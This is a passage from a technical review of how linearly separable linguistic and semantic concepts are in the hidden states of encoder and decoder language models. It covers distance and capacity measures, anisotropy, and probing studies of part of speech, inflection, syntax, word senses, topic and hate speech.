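where Σ is the covariance matrix within the classes: its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and its other entries measure how pairs of coordinates vary together. In the example Δ is exactly 6. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance and are equally common, the best possible accuracy is the probability that a standard normal variable is below Δ/2. The drawback is that Σ has no inverse when there are fewer examples than dimensions, so with 200 texts and 1,000 dimensions a researcher must first reduce the dimensions or adjust the estimate of Σ.

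### Differences in spread

Two classes can also have the same average and differ in how they vary around it. Ponde and colleagues test for this by reducing the vectors to 50 dimensions with principal component analysis, estimating a covariance matrix for each class and computing

F̃ = ‖Σ₁ − Σ₂‖ / ½(‖Σ₁‖ + ‖Σ₂‖)

where ‖Σ‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. F̃ is 0 if the two matrices are identical and can never exceed 2. If the classes vary by equal amounts but along entirely different axes, it is √2 ≈ 1.41.

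In the previous section, a projection p was close to 0 when a concept was present and close to −3 or +3 when it was absent. If the noise has variance 1 and both signs are equally common, p has variance 1 when the concept is present and 10 when it is absent. F̃ is then 9/5.5 ≈ 1.64 along that direction, although no linear classifier can separate the classes there. In the 1,000-dimensional example, the true covariances are identical, so F̃ is 0, but a linear classifier is almost always right. F̃ therefore measures a difference in covariance, which a linear probe cannot use, and is more comparable to a nonlinear probe than to a linear one.

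The raw value of F̃ is hard to interpret because small samples inflate it. Two samples of 100 vectors from the same 50-dimensional distribution, with equal variance in all directions, would give an F̃ of about 0.8. Ponde and colleagues therefore use a permutation test. They shuffle the class labels 1,000 times, recompute F̃ each time, and check how often a shuffled value is at least as large as the real one. If this happens in fewer than 5% of the shuffles, they can reject chance as the explanation for the difference.

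As described, though, the test can report a difference in spread that does not exist when the two classes have different averages. Shuffling mixes the classes, so the gap between their averages adds the same large term to both shuffled covariances and makes them look more alike. For example, two classes of 100 vectors in 50 dimensions, with identical covariances and averages 6 standard deviations apart, give an F̃ of about 0.82 with the real labels and about 0.62 with shuffled labels. Subtracting each class's own average before shuffling avoids this. The problem is small when the averages nearly coincide, as they do for the hate-speech data.

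### Manifold capacity

The measures so far compare two classes, while manifold capacity applies to many classes at once. The classes could be 80 different words, each with its own cloud of vectors from different contexts. Neuroscientists call such a cloud a manifold.

Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017), in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, randomly label each of P point clouds in N dimensions plus or minus, and ask whether a hyperplane through the origin separates the plus clouds from the minus clouds. When P and N are large, the probability that such a hyperplane exists drops sharply from almost 1 to almost 0 at a critical value of P/N, called the capacity α.

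If each cloud is a single point, Cover's theorem gives α = 2. At the other extreme, suppose that each cloud extends without limit in D directions. The weight vector w must then be perpendicular to all DP of those directions, because otherwise some points of a cloud would land on the wrong side. This leaves N − DP dimensions in which to separate P points, so P = 2(N − DP) at the limit, and

α = P/N = 2/(1 + 2D)

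With random labels in 768 dimensions, a linear classifier could separate about 1,536 single points but only about 73 clouds that extend without limit in 10 directions.

Real clouds fall in between, and their capacity depends mostly on three properties. The first two come from what Chung and colleagues call anchor points. The weight vector of the hyperplane with the widest margin is a weighted sum of points, at most one from each cloud or its convex hull, and these are the anchor points. A cloud's anchor point moves when the other clouds change position or label. The radius R is the root mean square distance of the anchor points from the cloud's centre, relative to the centre's distance from the origin. The dimension D is the effective number of directions in which they spread. For D above about 5, the capacity is approximately

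α ≈ α₀(κ), with κ = R√D / √(1 + R²)

where α₀(κ) is the capacity for single points that must all keep a margin κ from the hyperplane. Its value is 1/α₀(κ) = (1 + κ²)Φ(κ) + κφ(κ), with Φ the standard normal distribution function and φ its density. In effect, a cloud bulges towards the hyperplane by about R√D, so separating clouds is like separating their centres with that much room to spare. A radius of 0.2 and a dimension of 25 give a capacity of 0.53. Halving the radius raises it to 0.96, and cutting the dimension to a quarter has nearly the same effect.

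The third property is the correlation between the clouds' centres. Chung and colleagues assumed that there was none. *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* (Cohen, Chung and colleagues, 2020) extended the theory to correlated clouds and applied it to networks that classify images. In AlexNet, the clouds' dimension fell from above 80 in the early layers to about 20 in the last, their radius fell from above 1.4 to 0.8, and capacity rose. An untrained copy showed very little of these changes. *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (2020) applied the method to BERT-type encoders and GPT, and measured centre correlation as the average absolute correlation between pairs of class averages.

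The minimum capacity depends on the number of examples per class, M. If P classes have no structure, their examples are M × P unrelated points and capacity is 2/M, or 0.04 with 50 examples per class. A researcher comparing two models should therefore use the same M and report capacity relative to shuffled classes.

Capacity also differs from a probe because it averages over all ways of dividing the classes into two groups, most of which correspond to no concept. A model could therefore separate singular from plural nouns perfectly and still have a low capacity for nouns. Capacity is not informative for a single yes-or-no concept, which has only two classes.

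### What stays the same when coordinates change

Suppose that someone replaces every hidden state h with h′ = Ah + t, where A is any invertible matrix and t any fixed vector. This is an invertible affine map: it can rotate, stretch, skew and shift the vectors. If w and b separate two classes before the change, then

w′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀw and b′ = b − w′·t

separate them afterwards, because w′·h′ + b′ = w·h + b for every example. All the scores are the same, so linear separability survives any such map. Distances and cosines generally don't.

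Adding (10, 10) to each of the four noun vectors turns the plurals into (12, 13) and (13, 12) and the singulars into (10, 11) and (11, 10). All six pairwise cosines are then above 0.995, including the one between the singulars, which was 0, but every distance is unchanged. Subtracting the average of the four original vectors instead gives cosines of 0.6 within each class and −0.6 or −1 between classes. A third change stretches the vectors tenfold parallel to the boundary.

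| Change to the four nouns | Euclidean ratio | Cosine ratio | Linearly separable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.12 | 0.57 | Yes |
| Add (10, 10) | 2.12 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Subtract the average | 2.12 | 4.50 | Yes |
| Stretch tenfold along the boundary | 0.61 | 0.53 | Yes |

Capacity is more robust in principle, because a hyperplane whose normal is perpendicular to an added vector is unaffected by it, and this restriction removes only one dimension. However, adding the vector changes both the radius and the centre correlation. One common method also estimates capacity by finding the number of features at which half of the random labellings are separable, and its result depends on which coordinates count as features.

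### Anisotropy and outlier dimensions

The vectors in language models already have a large shift of this kind. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured anisotropy as the average cosine between the vectors of randomly chosen words, which would be 0 if the vectors pointed evenly in all directions. In the decoder GPT-2, it was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and then rose steeply, until any two words in layer 12 had a cosine of almost 1. Anisotropy also tended to rise with depth in BERT, but was much higher in the second-to-last layer than in the last.

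A raw cosine means little without a baseline, the average cosine between random words in the same layer. If the vectors for "dog" in different contexts have an average cosine of 0.95 and the baseline is 0.99, the vectors for "dog" are less alike than those of unrelated words. Ethayarajh therefore subtracts each layer's baseline before comparing models.

A few coordinates produce most of the high average cosine between token vectors. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) split the cosine of two vectors into one term per coordinate, uᵢvᵢ/(‖u‖‖v‖), and averaged each term over 500,000 pairs of tokens. In layer 11 of BERT, the average cosine was 0.51, and one of the 768 coordinates contributed 88% of it. In the last layer of GPT-2, the average was 0.89, and three coordinates contributed 97%. These coordinates have averages far from zero and unusually large variances. Timkey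 and van Schijndel call them rogue dimensions, and other researchers call them outlier dimensions.

Both features distort the distance measures without reducing a linear classifier's accuracy. In the 1,000-dimensional example, if the midpoint between the classes is at the origin, cosines average about 0.009 within a class and −0.009 between classes. Adding 100 to one noise coordinate changes these averages to 0.909 and 0.908, but the cosine ratio stays at about 1.018 because the shift shrinks all the cosine distances by the same factor. A large variance distorts the ratios more. If one noise coordinate has a standard deviation of 50 instead of 1, the Euclidean ratio falls from 1.009 to 1.003. The best accuracy is still 99.87% after either change.

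When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top coordinate from layer 11 of BERT, the new cosine similarities explained under 5% of the variance in the original ones. Removing three coordinates from GPT-2's last layer reduced this share to 23%. Yet setting such coordinates to zero in GPT-2 barely changed its predictions. The outlier coordinates respond strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text, which is a problem because researchers often use the vector at one of these places to represent a whole sentence.

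Their preferred remedy is to standardise each coordinate by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. This brought cosines closer to human judgments of word similarity in all but the early layers of BERT. It also removed the apparent decline in the last layers, so a drop in cosine-based quality near the end of a network may be an artefact. Subtracting the average alone helped most models but not the last layer of GPT-2, where a few high-variance coordinates still dominated the cosines.

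The evidence for a difference between encoders and decoders is mixed. GPT-2 was more anisotropic than BERT in both studies. But RoBERTa, which has the same attention mask as BERT and is also trained to predict masked words, reached an anisotropy of 0.75 in its last layer, closer to GPT-2's 0.89 than to BERT's maximum of 0.51. The attention mask and training task therefore cannot explain all of the variation.

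*The Shape of Learning* (2023) later reported a clearer contrast in how anisotropy changes with depth. In decoders, it follows a bell shape that peaks in the middle layers. Encoders lack this shape, and their levels are fairly similar from one model to another. The decoder result differs from Ethayarajh's data, in which GPT-2's anisotropy rises steeply towards the last layer. This may be partly because the studies examined different models, and measures of anisotropy also differ in whether they subtract the average first.

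The newest measurements use dimension instead of cosines. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) compares the intrinsic dimension of hidden states, roughly the number of coordinates needed to describe the vectors near any one point, with the number of linear directions that carry variance. For a circle, these are 1 and 2. In the models studied, the intrinsic dimension was much smaller than the number of linear directions. The encoder compressed its hidden states in the intermediate layers, while the decoders first expanded them and then compressed them strongly in the last layer. If this pattern is general, comparing encoders and decoders at their last layers, or at the same relative depth, would compare them at different stages of compression. None of these measures involves a labelled concept, so the difference doesn't show that either design separates concepts better.

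### Which representations count as the same

Because shifting or stretching the vectors can change a result so much, a researcher has to decide whether the changed vectors still count as the same representation. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that any claim about linear representation must state which changes it treats this way. They consider three increasingly broad sets of changes. Isometries (rotations, reflections and shifts) preserve distances. Similarities also allow uniform rescaling, which preserves ratios of distances. Affine maps allow any invertible linear change as well as shifts, and preserve only properties such as rank, subspaces and linear separability.

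A claim is stronger if it holds under a broader set of transformations. The claim that a linear classifier can recover plurality can hold under all affine maps, whereas the claim that plural nouns are closer to one another than to singular nouns holds only under similarity transformations. Common practice can narrow a claim without anyone noticing. For example, the regularization penalty in an ordinary linear probe ties the result to the scale of the vectors.

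Attention compares positions by taking dot products between two kinds of vectors, queries and keys. In ordinary attention, multiplying the queries by an invertible matrix and the keys by its inverse transpose leaves every dot product between a query and a key unchanged, and hence the model's output too. It can still change the cosines among the keys, so two sets of weights that compute the same function can give different cosines. The change does not affect the hidden states that layers output, which are the vectors most comparisons use.

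One objection is that training produces a single set of weights, whose geometry is a real fact about the model people use. Yao and colleagues accept this but reply that researchers who want to generalise must show that the geometry is stable across training runs. That seems right for comparisons of architecture, which are claims about encoders and decoders in general. But allowing every linear map can make a comparison uninformative. If two models have at least as many dimensions as there are examples, an invertible linear map can usually match their vectors exactly on those examples, so the models look equivalent whatever they represent. Testing on unseen examples avoids this problem, as it does with probes.

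### Choosing a measure

The right measure depends on what someone wants to do with the vectors. A poor cosine ratio is a weakness for a search engine that ranks documents by cosine, even if a probe would score 99% on the same vectors. Someone who plans to train a classifier can ignore the ratio.

| Question | Suitable measure | Changes that leave it the same |
|---|---|---|
| Can a linear classifier recover the concept? | Probe accuracy on unseen examples, or Mahalanobis distance | Any invertible affine map, if the probe has an offset and no penalty |
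| Do raw distances group texts by concept? | Euclidean ratio | Shifts, rotations and uniform rescaling |
| Do raw cosines group texts by concept? | Cosine ratio | Rotations and uniform rescaling |
| Do classes differ in spread? | F̃ with a permutation test on centred classes | Shifts, rotations and uniform rescaling |
| How many classes can a linear classifier divide at random? | Manifold capacity, relative to shuffled classes | Rotations and uniform rescaling |
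| Do a few coordinates dominate the cosines? | Average cosine of random pairs, split by coordinate | Uniform rescaling |

The first row is the relevant one for comparing how linearly separable concepts are in encoders and decoders. Distance ratios can support a probe result if both models' vectors are standardised and reduced to the same number of dimensions. If the ratios differ but probe accuracy does not, the models differ in geometry rather than in linear separability.

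## Word-level concepts: part of speech, morphology and syntax

Researchers have probed language models for part of speech more often than for any other concept. Other word-level concepts include morphology (the forms of words, such as plural and past tense) and syntax (the grammatical relations between words). In the largest comparison so far, small encoders did clearly better than small decoders on these concepts. However, that comparison used only the last layer of each model. A newer study that probed every layer found plural, tense and similar features easy to read in both encoders and decoders.

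Word-level probing of transformers became popular in 2019, when Liu and colleagues and Tenney and colleagues trained probes on ELMo, the first GPT and BERT. *Decoding Probing* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2024) points out that Tenney and colleagues combined information from several layers, so their scores do not show which layer held it. Most later work concentrated on BERT. *Holmes* (Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 274 probing studies and found that researchers had probed BERT on 72% of all tasks. They had probed only 23% of the models on part of speech, the most popular task.

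### What Holmes measures

Waldis and colleagues built the Holmes benchmark to test many models on the same tasks. It has 208 datasets covering 66 linguistic phenomena, which they group into five types. They ran it on 59 models: 6 encoders, 37 decoders, 14 encoder-decoders and 2 sets of static word vectors.

| Type | Datasets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Morphology | 19 | Is "the cucumber were hurled into the air" grammatical? |
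| Syntax | 75 | Which part of speech is "cucumber"? |
| Semantics | 67 | Which role does a phrase play in the event, such as direction? |
| Reasoning | 19 | Does the sentence contain a negation? |
| Discourse | 28 | Is this clause central to the text or supporting? |

Each dataset has its own linear probe, trained on hidden states from the model's last layer. If a label applies to a word, the probe's input is that word's vector, or the average of its token vectors if it has several tokens. If the label applies to a phrase or sentence, the input is usually the average of all its token vectors. The score is a correlation for numerical labels and macro F1 for the rest. Macro F1 is the average of per-class scores that account for both missed cases and false alarms, so a rare part of speech counts as much as a common one.

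The type names can be misleading, because the morphology datasets consist of whole sentences that the probe must classify as grammatical or ungrammatical, rather than nouns to classify as singular or plural. Most of these sentences come from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs with one grammatical sentence in each. BLiMP and a similar collection, Zorro, supply 88 of the 208 datasets, so over 40% of Holmes tests judgements about whole sentences, though many of these judgements depend on the form of one word.

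Waldis and colleagues also ran several of the checks needed for linear probes. Scores varied by only 0.02 on average across five random seeds. Transmitting the labels took about half as many bits as it would without the hidden states, and selectivity averaged 0.31. To save computing time, they computed selectivity only for models with 10 to 200 million parameters, so this check does not cover the large decoders. They trained every probe with the same learning rate and dropout, which may suit some models better than others because the models differ greatly in width.

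### The encoders' lead

The main comparison between designs uses the mean winning rate, or how often a model beats other models across the datasets. Encoders won 52% of the time and decoders 21%, counting only models with up to 220 million parameters because no large encoders were available. According to the Holmes project page, encoders led on all five types, with the widest gap in morphology and syntax.

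If these small models had been compared only with one another, their winning rates would have averaged about 50%. The reported rates average less than 40%, so the comparison must also include larger models. The small encoders therefore outperform about half of a group made up mostly of much larger models, which is impressive.

The comparison has two weaknesses. A winning rate ignores margins, so a model that loses every comparison by half a point gets the same 0% as one that loses by 30 points. The decoders also lack variety. Four of the five in this size range are Pythia models (two sizes, each trained once on the full data and once with duplicate texts removed), and the fifth is GPT-2. Waldis and colleagues write that they compared five encoders with six decoders, but their list of models has six encoders and five decoders in this range.

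In a second test, which included larger decoders, Waldis and colleagues measured the probe's accuracy on each of the 20 most common tokens, such as "the", in three part-of-speech datasets. BERT and RoBERTa had a higher median accuracy and less variation than GPT-2, which is about the same size. Pythia with 12 billion parameters and Llama-2 with 70 billion did better than GPT-2 but worse than the encoders. Waldis and colleagues therefore claim that even 70-billion-parameter decoders do not represent words as stably as a 110-million-parameter encoder. But the test covered only common tokens and did not directly measure how much a word's vector changes between contexts.

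Their explanation is that a decoder's context depends on a word's position. "The" has no words before it at the start of a sentence but may have twenty later on. This probably matters for some tokens, but it can't fully explain mistakes on "the", which is almost always a determiner. A probe could tag it correctly from a fixed vector without any context. If a decoder's last layer leads to mistakes on "the", it is more likely because the layer has partly replaced information about the current word with something else.

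### Size and instruction tuning

Waldis and colleagues studied the effect of model size in two families, Pythia (decoders) and T5 (encoder-decoders). Winning rates rose with size in both, from about 20% to 60% for Pythia and from about 40% to 70% for T5. The rates for morphology and syntax started low, jumped once Pythia passed 0.5 billion parameters and T5 passed 1 billion, and then improved slowly. The rates for the other three types started higher and rose more steadily. A small decoder's poor result on grammar is therefore partly due to its size, and the 52% to 21% comparison used only models below these thresholds.

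Instruction tuning is further training on instructions paired with good answers. Waldis and colleagues compared 11 tuned models with their original versions and found that the effects varied widely.

| Type | Smallest change in winning rate | Largest change |
|---|---|---|
| Morphology | −8% | +41% |
| Syntax | −4% | +15% |
| Semantics | −13% | +6% |
| Reasoning | −8% | +11% |
| Discourse | −13% | +13% |

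FLAN-UL2, an encoder-decoder with 20 billion parameters, had the 41% gain and ranked first overall. Among the decoders, the chat version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 gained 24% on morphology, while the chat version of the 7-billion-parameter model lost 8%. The average gains were largest in morphology (10%) and syntax (5%), and Waldis and colleagues conclude from this that tuned models get better at mimicking language than at understanding it. This conclusion seems too strong, because reasoning, which they count as part of understanding, gained 4% on average, and the study covers 11 models with changes in both directions.

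The table shows that instruction tuning can change a model's morphology score substantially, even though it leaves the attention mask and number of parameters unchanged. The information that can be read linearly from the last layer therefore depends considerably on training, and a gap between an encoder and a decoder does not necessarily come from the mask.

Computing the hidden states of a model with 70 billion parameters takes about six GPU days, and training the probes takes two more. Waldis and colleagues therefore offer FlashHolmes, a smaller version of the benchmark that drops 18 datasets with restrictive licences and keeps 1/32 of the training examples. It needs about 3% of the computation, and they estimate that a model's rank typically shifts by no more than about 1.5 places.

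### Reading only the last layer

*LLM-based Embeddings* (2026) explains that training optimises a decoder's last-layer hidden state at each position to predict the next token, which favours features that distinguish that token from the alternatives. In the paper's example, two sentences, one about a merger and one about an operation, both lead up to the word "done". The texts have little in common, but the likely next words are similar, so training pushes the two final hidden states towards each other. Similarly, the final vector at "the" must indicate which nouns or adjectives could follow, while recording that the current word is a determiner is less important.

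BERT's last layer is also trained for prediction, but mostly at positions where the input word has been masked or replaced. Only about 1.5% of all tokens (a tenth of the 15% chosen as targets) are predicted but left unchanged in the input, and for these the correct prediction is the visible word itself. A probe on visible words therefore reads vectors that BERT has little training pressure to shift away from the current word.

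Results from individual layers support the idea that the last layer is a poor choice for decoders. He et al. probed all 48 layers of GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, on the 67 BLiMP tasks, using the last token of each sentence. Each task's probe first reached 99% of its best F1 score at about layer 14 for syntax, 16 for morphology and 20 for phenomena on the border between syntax and meaning. Scores declined slightly after roughly the first third of the network.

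The decline was small, so it probably explains only part of the gap in Holmes. He et al. also didn't test an encoder, which might show just as large a decline between its best layer and its last.

They found that a probe on averaged static GloVe vectors reached an F1 above 0.9 on 26 of the 67 BLiMP tasks. Such an average contains no information about word order or context, so a probe can solve these tasks using only which words occur. Holmes uses the same 67 tasks, so some of its grammar scores may reflect how well a model preserves word identity.

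### Reading one position

The choice of token position can also put decoders at a disadvantage. In "And then, the cucumber were hurled into the air", a decoder's vectors at "And", "then", "the" and "cucumber" are the same as in the correct sentence, because the error comes later. In an encoder, every vector can reflect the error. Holmes averages over all tokens, so for a decoder almost half of the vectors in the average contain no sign of the error. He et al. avoided this problem by using the last token.

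Labeling a single word is difficult when the label depends on what follows. "That" is a determiner in "I know that man" and a conjunction in "I know that she left", but a decoder has the same hidden state at "that" in both because the preceding words are the same. No probe can tell the two apart from that vector, however large the model is. A probe could use the hidden state at the next word, but Holmes doesn't do this. The problem would affect several of the most common English tokens, and it explains errors on "that" better than errors on "the".

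Probing the last layer at the word itself is still reasonable, because it tests the vectors someone would get by using the model's output directly. Holmes provides good evidence that encoders are better for that purpose. It provides much weaker evidence that decoders represent grammar less linearly, since a decoder may hold the same information in an earlier layer or at a later position.

### Hidden words and visible words

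Within encoders, it also matters whether the model is predicting a word or representing a visible one. *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* measured manifold capacity, the number of classes per dimension that a hyperplane can separate when the classes are randomly assigned to two groups. It tested BERT, its variants RoBERTa, ALBERT and DistilBERT, and the first GPT. The classes included the 80 most frequent words of a news corpus and 33 parts of speech, with 50 examples of each.

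In the masked condition, the researchers replaced a word with BERT's mask token, took the hidden state at that token and labelled it with the masked word or its part of speech. Capacity rose with depth because the hidden state contains little more than position in early layers, and later layers add information from the context about the missing word. In the unmasked condition, where the word was visible, capacity fell with depth, steeply for classes defined by word and gently for parts of speech. The input vectors already separate different words very well, and mixing in context blurs these differences. One sentence in the supplement gives the opposite trends for words, but the explanation after it and the main text match the trends described here.

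Part of speech behaved differently for 25 ambiguous words the researchers picked, such as "back", "cut" and "close", each of which occurs as at least three parts of speech. For these words, capacity at visible positions rose with depth and was highest in the middle layers. This makes sense, because the input vector of "cut" cannot show whether it is a noun or a verb, so the layers have to compute that. For most words, the input nearly determines the part of speech, and further processing can only preserve or degrade that information.

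In a related experiment, the amount of training data changed which layers of BERT seemed to represent part of speech best. The researchers trained linear classifiers for part of speech on the vectors of visible words. With 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing, accuracy rose with depth, as Liu and colleagues had found in 2019, but it fell with depth when only 10% was used for training and 90% for testing.

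The paper suggests how both trends can arise. In later layers, the noun and verb uses of each word move apart, but the two classes as a whole become more mixed because the words spread out and overlap. A classifier with many examples can probably learn the finer distinctions, while one with few examples does better when each word forms a tight cluster. Sample size could affect a comparison of architectures in the same way. FlashHolmes provides some evidence against this, since its rankings of models hardly changed with 1/32 of the training data, but those rankings involve only last layers.

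The results for GPT need more caution. The paper defines masking only for BERT-type models, and the first GPT has no placeholder token in its vocabulary. The figures still include a masked curve for GPT, and the paper doesn't explain what replaced the word. The natural equivalent would be to take the hidden state at the preceding word, from which a decoder predicts the next word, and label it with the next word's part of speech. Since we don't know whether the paper used this method, we can't treat the masked curve as evidence about prediction in decoders. The unmasked curve for GPT doesn't have this problem, and it follows the same downward trend as the encoders' curves.

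The curves also cannot show whether parts of speech are more separable in one model than in another, because the researchers divided each capacity by its value in the model's first layer. A rise from 0.05 to 0.10 therefore looks the same as one from 0.20 to 0.40. The curves can still show that two models follow similar trends.

Fine-tuning can reverse the decline in capacity with depth. Training BERT further on part-of-speech tagging raised capacity at visible words from 0.09 to 0.24 within 50 updates, and the F1 score from 0.04 to 0.87. After that, capacity increased from layer to layer. The mask stayed the same throughout, so the decline in the original BERT depends on what it learned to predict.

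### Inflection in newer models

The largest study of word forms in recent decoders is *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025), which probed every layer of 25 models, including BERT, GPT-2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. The probes predicted an input word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, and its lexeme, the dictionary word it belongs to. For example, "walked" shares its lexeme with "walk" and its inflection with "jumped". Li and Subramani trained both a linear classifier and a small neural network on the representation of each word's last token.

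In English, linear probes identified inflection with about 90% to 100% accuracy at nearly every depth, in both encoders and decoders. Selectivity was between 0.4 and 0.6, which suggests that the probes did more than memorise words. Accuracy for the lexeme started at 80% to 100% and fell with depth, most in the encoders, less in small decoders and least in large ones.

The lexeme result means that the large decoders kept word identity more linearly readable than the encoders did, which is nearly the opposite of what one would expect from Holmes. But the comparison isn't clean, because the large decoders have much longer vectors, which can help a probe with many possible labels. Selectivity for the lexeme was also close to zero, so Li and Subramani attribute much of the early accuracy to surface correlations. In addition, the English results come from only three encoders (two sizes of BERT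 and DeBERTa-v3-large) and 16 decoders.

The inflection result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a decoder's last layer discards grammatical information, since accuracy does not drop sharply there. The two studies may still be compatible, because near-perfect accuracy leaves little room for differences and a winning rate magnifies small ones. If every encoder scored 97% and every decoder 95%, the encoders would win every comparison with a decoder, but a plot of accuracy would show two nearly identical lines. The tasks also differ. Plural and past tense are usually visible in the word itself, while part of speech and grammatical agreement depend more on context.

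Li and Subramani also tried to change a word's inflection, for example from "jumped" to "jumping", by adding the difference between two class averages to its hidden state. This usually worked in both designs, but the success rate dropped suddenly about three quarters of the way through DeBERTa's layers. They judged success by whether the linear probe's prediction changed, so the experiment confirms that inflection lies along a small number of directions but doesn't show that the models use them.

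### Grammatical relations

Syntax concerns pairs of words, so a probe for it needs a different form. A structural probe learns a matrix B that maps hidden states into a smaller space, where the squared distance between two words,

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

should match the number of steps between them in the sentence's grammatical tree. In "The chef cooked rice", "the" attaches to "chef", and "chef" and "rice" both attach to "cooked", so "the" is one step from "chef" and three from "rice". The researcher then links the words by the set of connections with the smallest total distance and counts how many correct links it contains. The probe is linear in the sense that B is a linear map, but it recovers a structure of distances and does not separate two classes.

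Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, applied structural probes to three encoders (BERT, DeBERTa-v3 and ModernBERT) and two decoders (GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J). They scored about 40 grammatical relations separately. Links to auxiliary verbs in passive sentences were among the easiest to recover, and links between a main clause and a clause beginning with "because" were among the hardest. In all five models, accuracy fell steeply over the first few words of distance between the linked words, then levelled off. Relations whose head words have more varied meanings were harder to recover.

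The similar pattern suggests that which relations are easy depends more on the language than on the attention mask. But the pattern covers only the order of difficulty within each model, and two models could share that order even if one recovers far more links than the other. The plots show each model's accuracy at its best layer, which avoids the problem of reading only the last layer. However, neither of the two decoders is recent.

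None of these newer studies repeats Holmes with ModernBERT or a similar encoder. Oota, Rowtula and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*, ran FlashHolmes only on decoders (Qwen2.5, Llama-3.2 and DeepSeek-R1 models). The Holmes ranking therefore applies to the last layers of an older set of models, with the strongest evidence from small ones, and does not support the general claim that decoders make word-level grammar less linearly readable. For inflection, the newer evidence points to little difference between encoders and decoders. For part of speech and syntax, a comparison of current encoders and decoders at their best layers is still missing. None of the existing comparisons uses matched pairs of models, so they cannot show whether a remaining gap is due to architecture.

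### Word meaning in context

Word senses are a harder test than inflection because the form of the word does not show which sense is meant. "Bank" is spelled the same whether it refers to a riverside or a company. The usual task is Word-in-Context, in which a model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

*Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) includes this task in a study of decoders with bidirectional attention enabled. It takes the target word's final-layer vector from each of the two sentences and gives a classifier one of three inputs: the cosine similarity of the vectors, the absolute differences between their coordinates, or the vectors concatenated.

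The choice of input affects whether a linear classifier can solve the task at all. Suppose "bank" has two senses, A and B, and the classifier receives the joined vectors u and v. Its score is w₁·u + w₂·v + b, a sum of one part for each sentence. If every use of a sense had the same vector, the scores would satisfy

s(A, A) + s(B, B) = s(A, B) + s(B, A)

The classifier would have to give positive scores to the two pairs on the left, which have the same meaning, and negative scores to the two on the right. This is impossible because a positive sum cannot equal a negative one. The task has the same structure as the exclusive-or example with film reviews, so a linear probe on joined vectors fails even if a hyperplane perfectly separates the two senses of "bank".

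The absolute differences avoid this because they are close to zero when the senses match and larger when they don't. However, outlier dimensions and differences in scale can distort them. A low Word-in-Context score can therefore result from how the researcher combined the vectors, even when the model represents both senses well.

Holmes tests word senses more directly than Word-in-Context does. One of its datasets labels each word in a sentence with a broad category of meaning, such as "person" for "mother", and a linear probe can predict such labels from a single vector. A better way to compare encoders with decoders would be to run a similar test on ambiguous words like "bank" at every layer, with the clue before the word in some sentences and after it in others. Word-in-Context scores alone would leave it unclear whether a decoder failed to represent the sense or the probe lacked a usable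 input.

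## Sentence-level concepts: topic, truth and hate speech

Topic, truth and hatefulness are properties of a whole sentence or passage, so a probe for them needs one pooled vector per text. Decoders separate scientific topics almost perfectly, and linear probes on decoders can often tell true statements from false ones. However, most recent studies of these concepts include no encoders. When researchers have run the same linear probe on many encoders and decoders, the decoders were slightly better at detecting references to protected groups, but the gap between the best encoders and the decoders was much smaller than the differences among the encoders.

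### Three pairs of concepts in gpt-oss-20b and BERT-large

Ponde and colleagues compared BERT-large with gpt-oss-20b, an open decoder from OpenAI, on three pairs of concepts, ordered from easiest to hardest for people to tell apart. They took 100 sentences per class and averaged the final-layer hidden states over all tokens. F̃ in the table is the difference in spread between the classes.

| Pair | Cosine ratio, gpt-oss-20b | Cosine ratio, BERT-large | F̃, gpt-oss-20b | F̃, BERT-large |
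|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science and Shakespeare | 1.406 | 1.487 | 1.238 | 1.267 |
| Information security and theory of computation | 1.358 | 1.505 | 1.268 | 1.195 |
| Hateful and other tweets | 1.012 | 1.012 | 0.416 | 0.492 |

The paper concludes that the classes become less separate as the distinction becomes less clear to people. The first two rows, which are the academic pairs, don't really support this. The paper describes a slight drop in the cosine ratios from the first to the second, but BERT's ratio rises. F̃ falls for BERT and rises for gpt-oss-20b. Each measure therefore puts the two pairs in the predicted order in only one of the two models.

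Differences between the datasets may also explain the large drop for hate speech. The academic pairs differ in vocabulary, and the first pair also differs in form. The computer science class consists of definitions, such as "Big-O notation describes the upper bound of an algorithm's growth rate", while the Shakespeare class consists of quotations, such as "Brevity is the soul of wit". A model could separate these two classes by style alone. The tweets all come from one collection about the 2020 US presidential election, so their two classes share a topic and a platform. Ponde and colleagues sensibly chose a single source to isolate the concept of hate speech, but they did not control the academic pairs in the same way.

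A better test would use a distinction that is obvious to people but leaves the topic unchanged, such as positive and negative reviews of the same films. If the cosine ratio for these reviews were also close to 1, human disagreement would be a poor explanation for the result on hate speech.

BERT's higher ratios on the academic pairs are also only weak evidence that encoders separate topics better. The study has only one model of each design, and gpt-oss-20b has about 60 times as many parameters as BERT and 2,880 dimensions instead of 1,024. If the noise within each class were spread evenly over d dimensions, the cosine ratio would be about 1 + Δ²/2d, where Δ is the distance between the class averages in standard deviations. For the first pair, this gives a Δ of about 32 for BERT and 48 for gpt-oss-20b, which reverses the ranking. Real noise is far from even, so neither value is realistic,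 but the calculation shows that the ranking can depend on how one accounts for the number of dimensions.

Ponde and colleagues did not train a probe and test it on unseen sentences. This omission matters most for hate speech, because a linear classifier can be accurate even when the ratio is close to 1. Their 200 tweets would be enough for a rough test with cross-validation, which means repeatedly training on most of the tweets and testing on the rest until each tweet has been tested once. The accuracy of guessing would have a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so 60% accuracy would be clearly better than chance.

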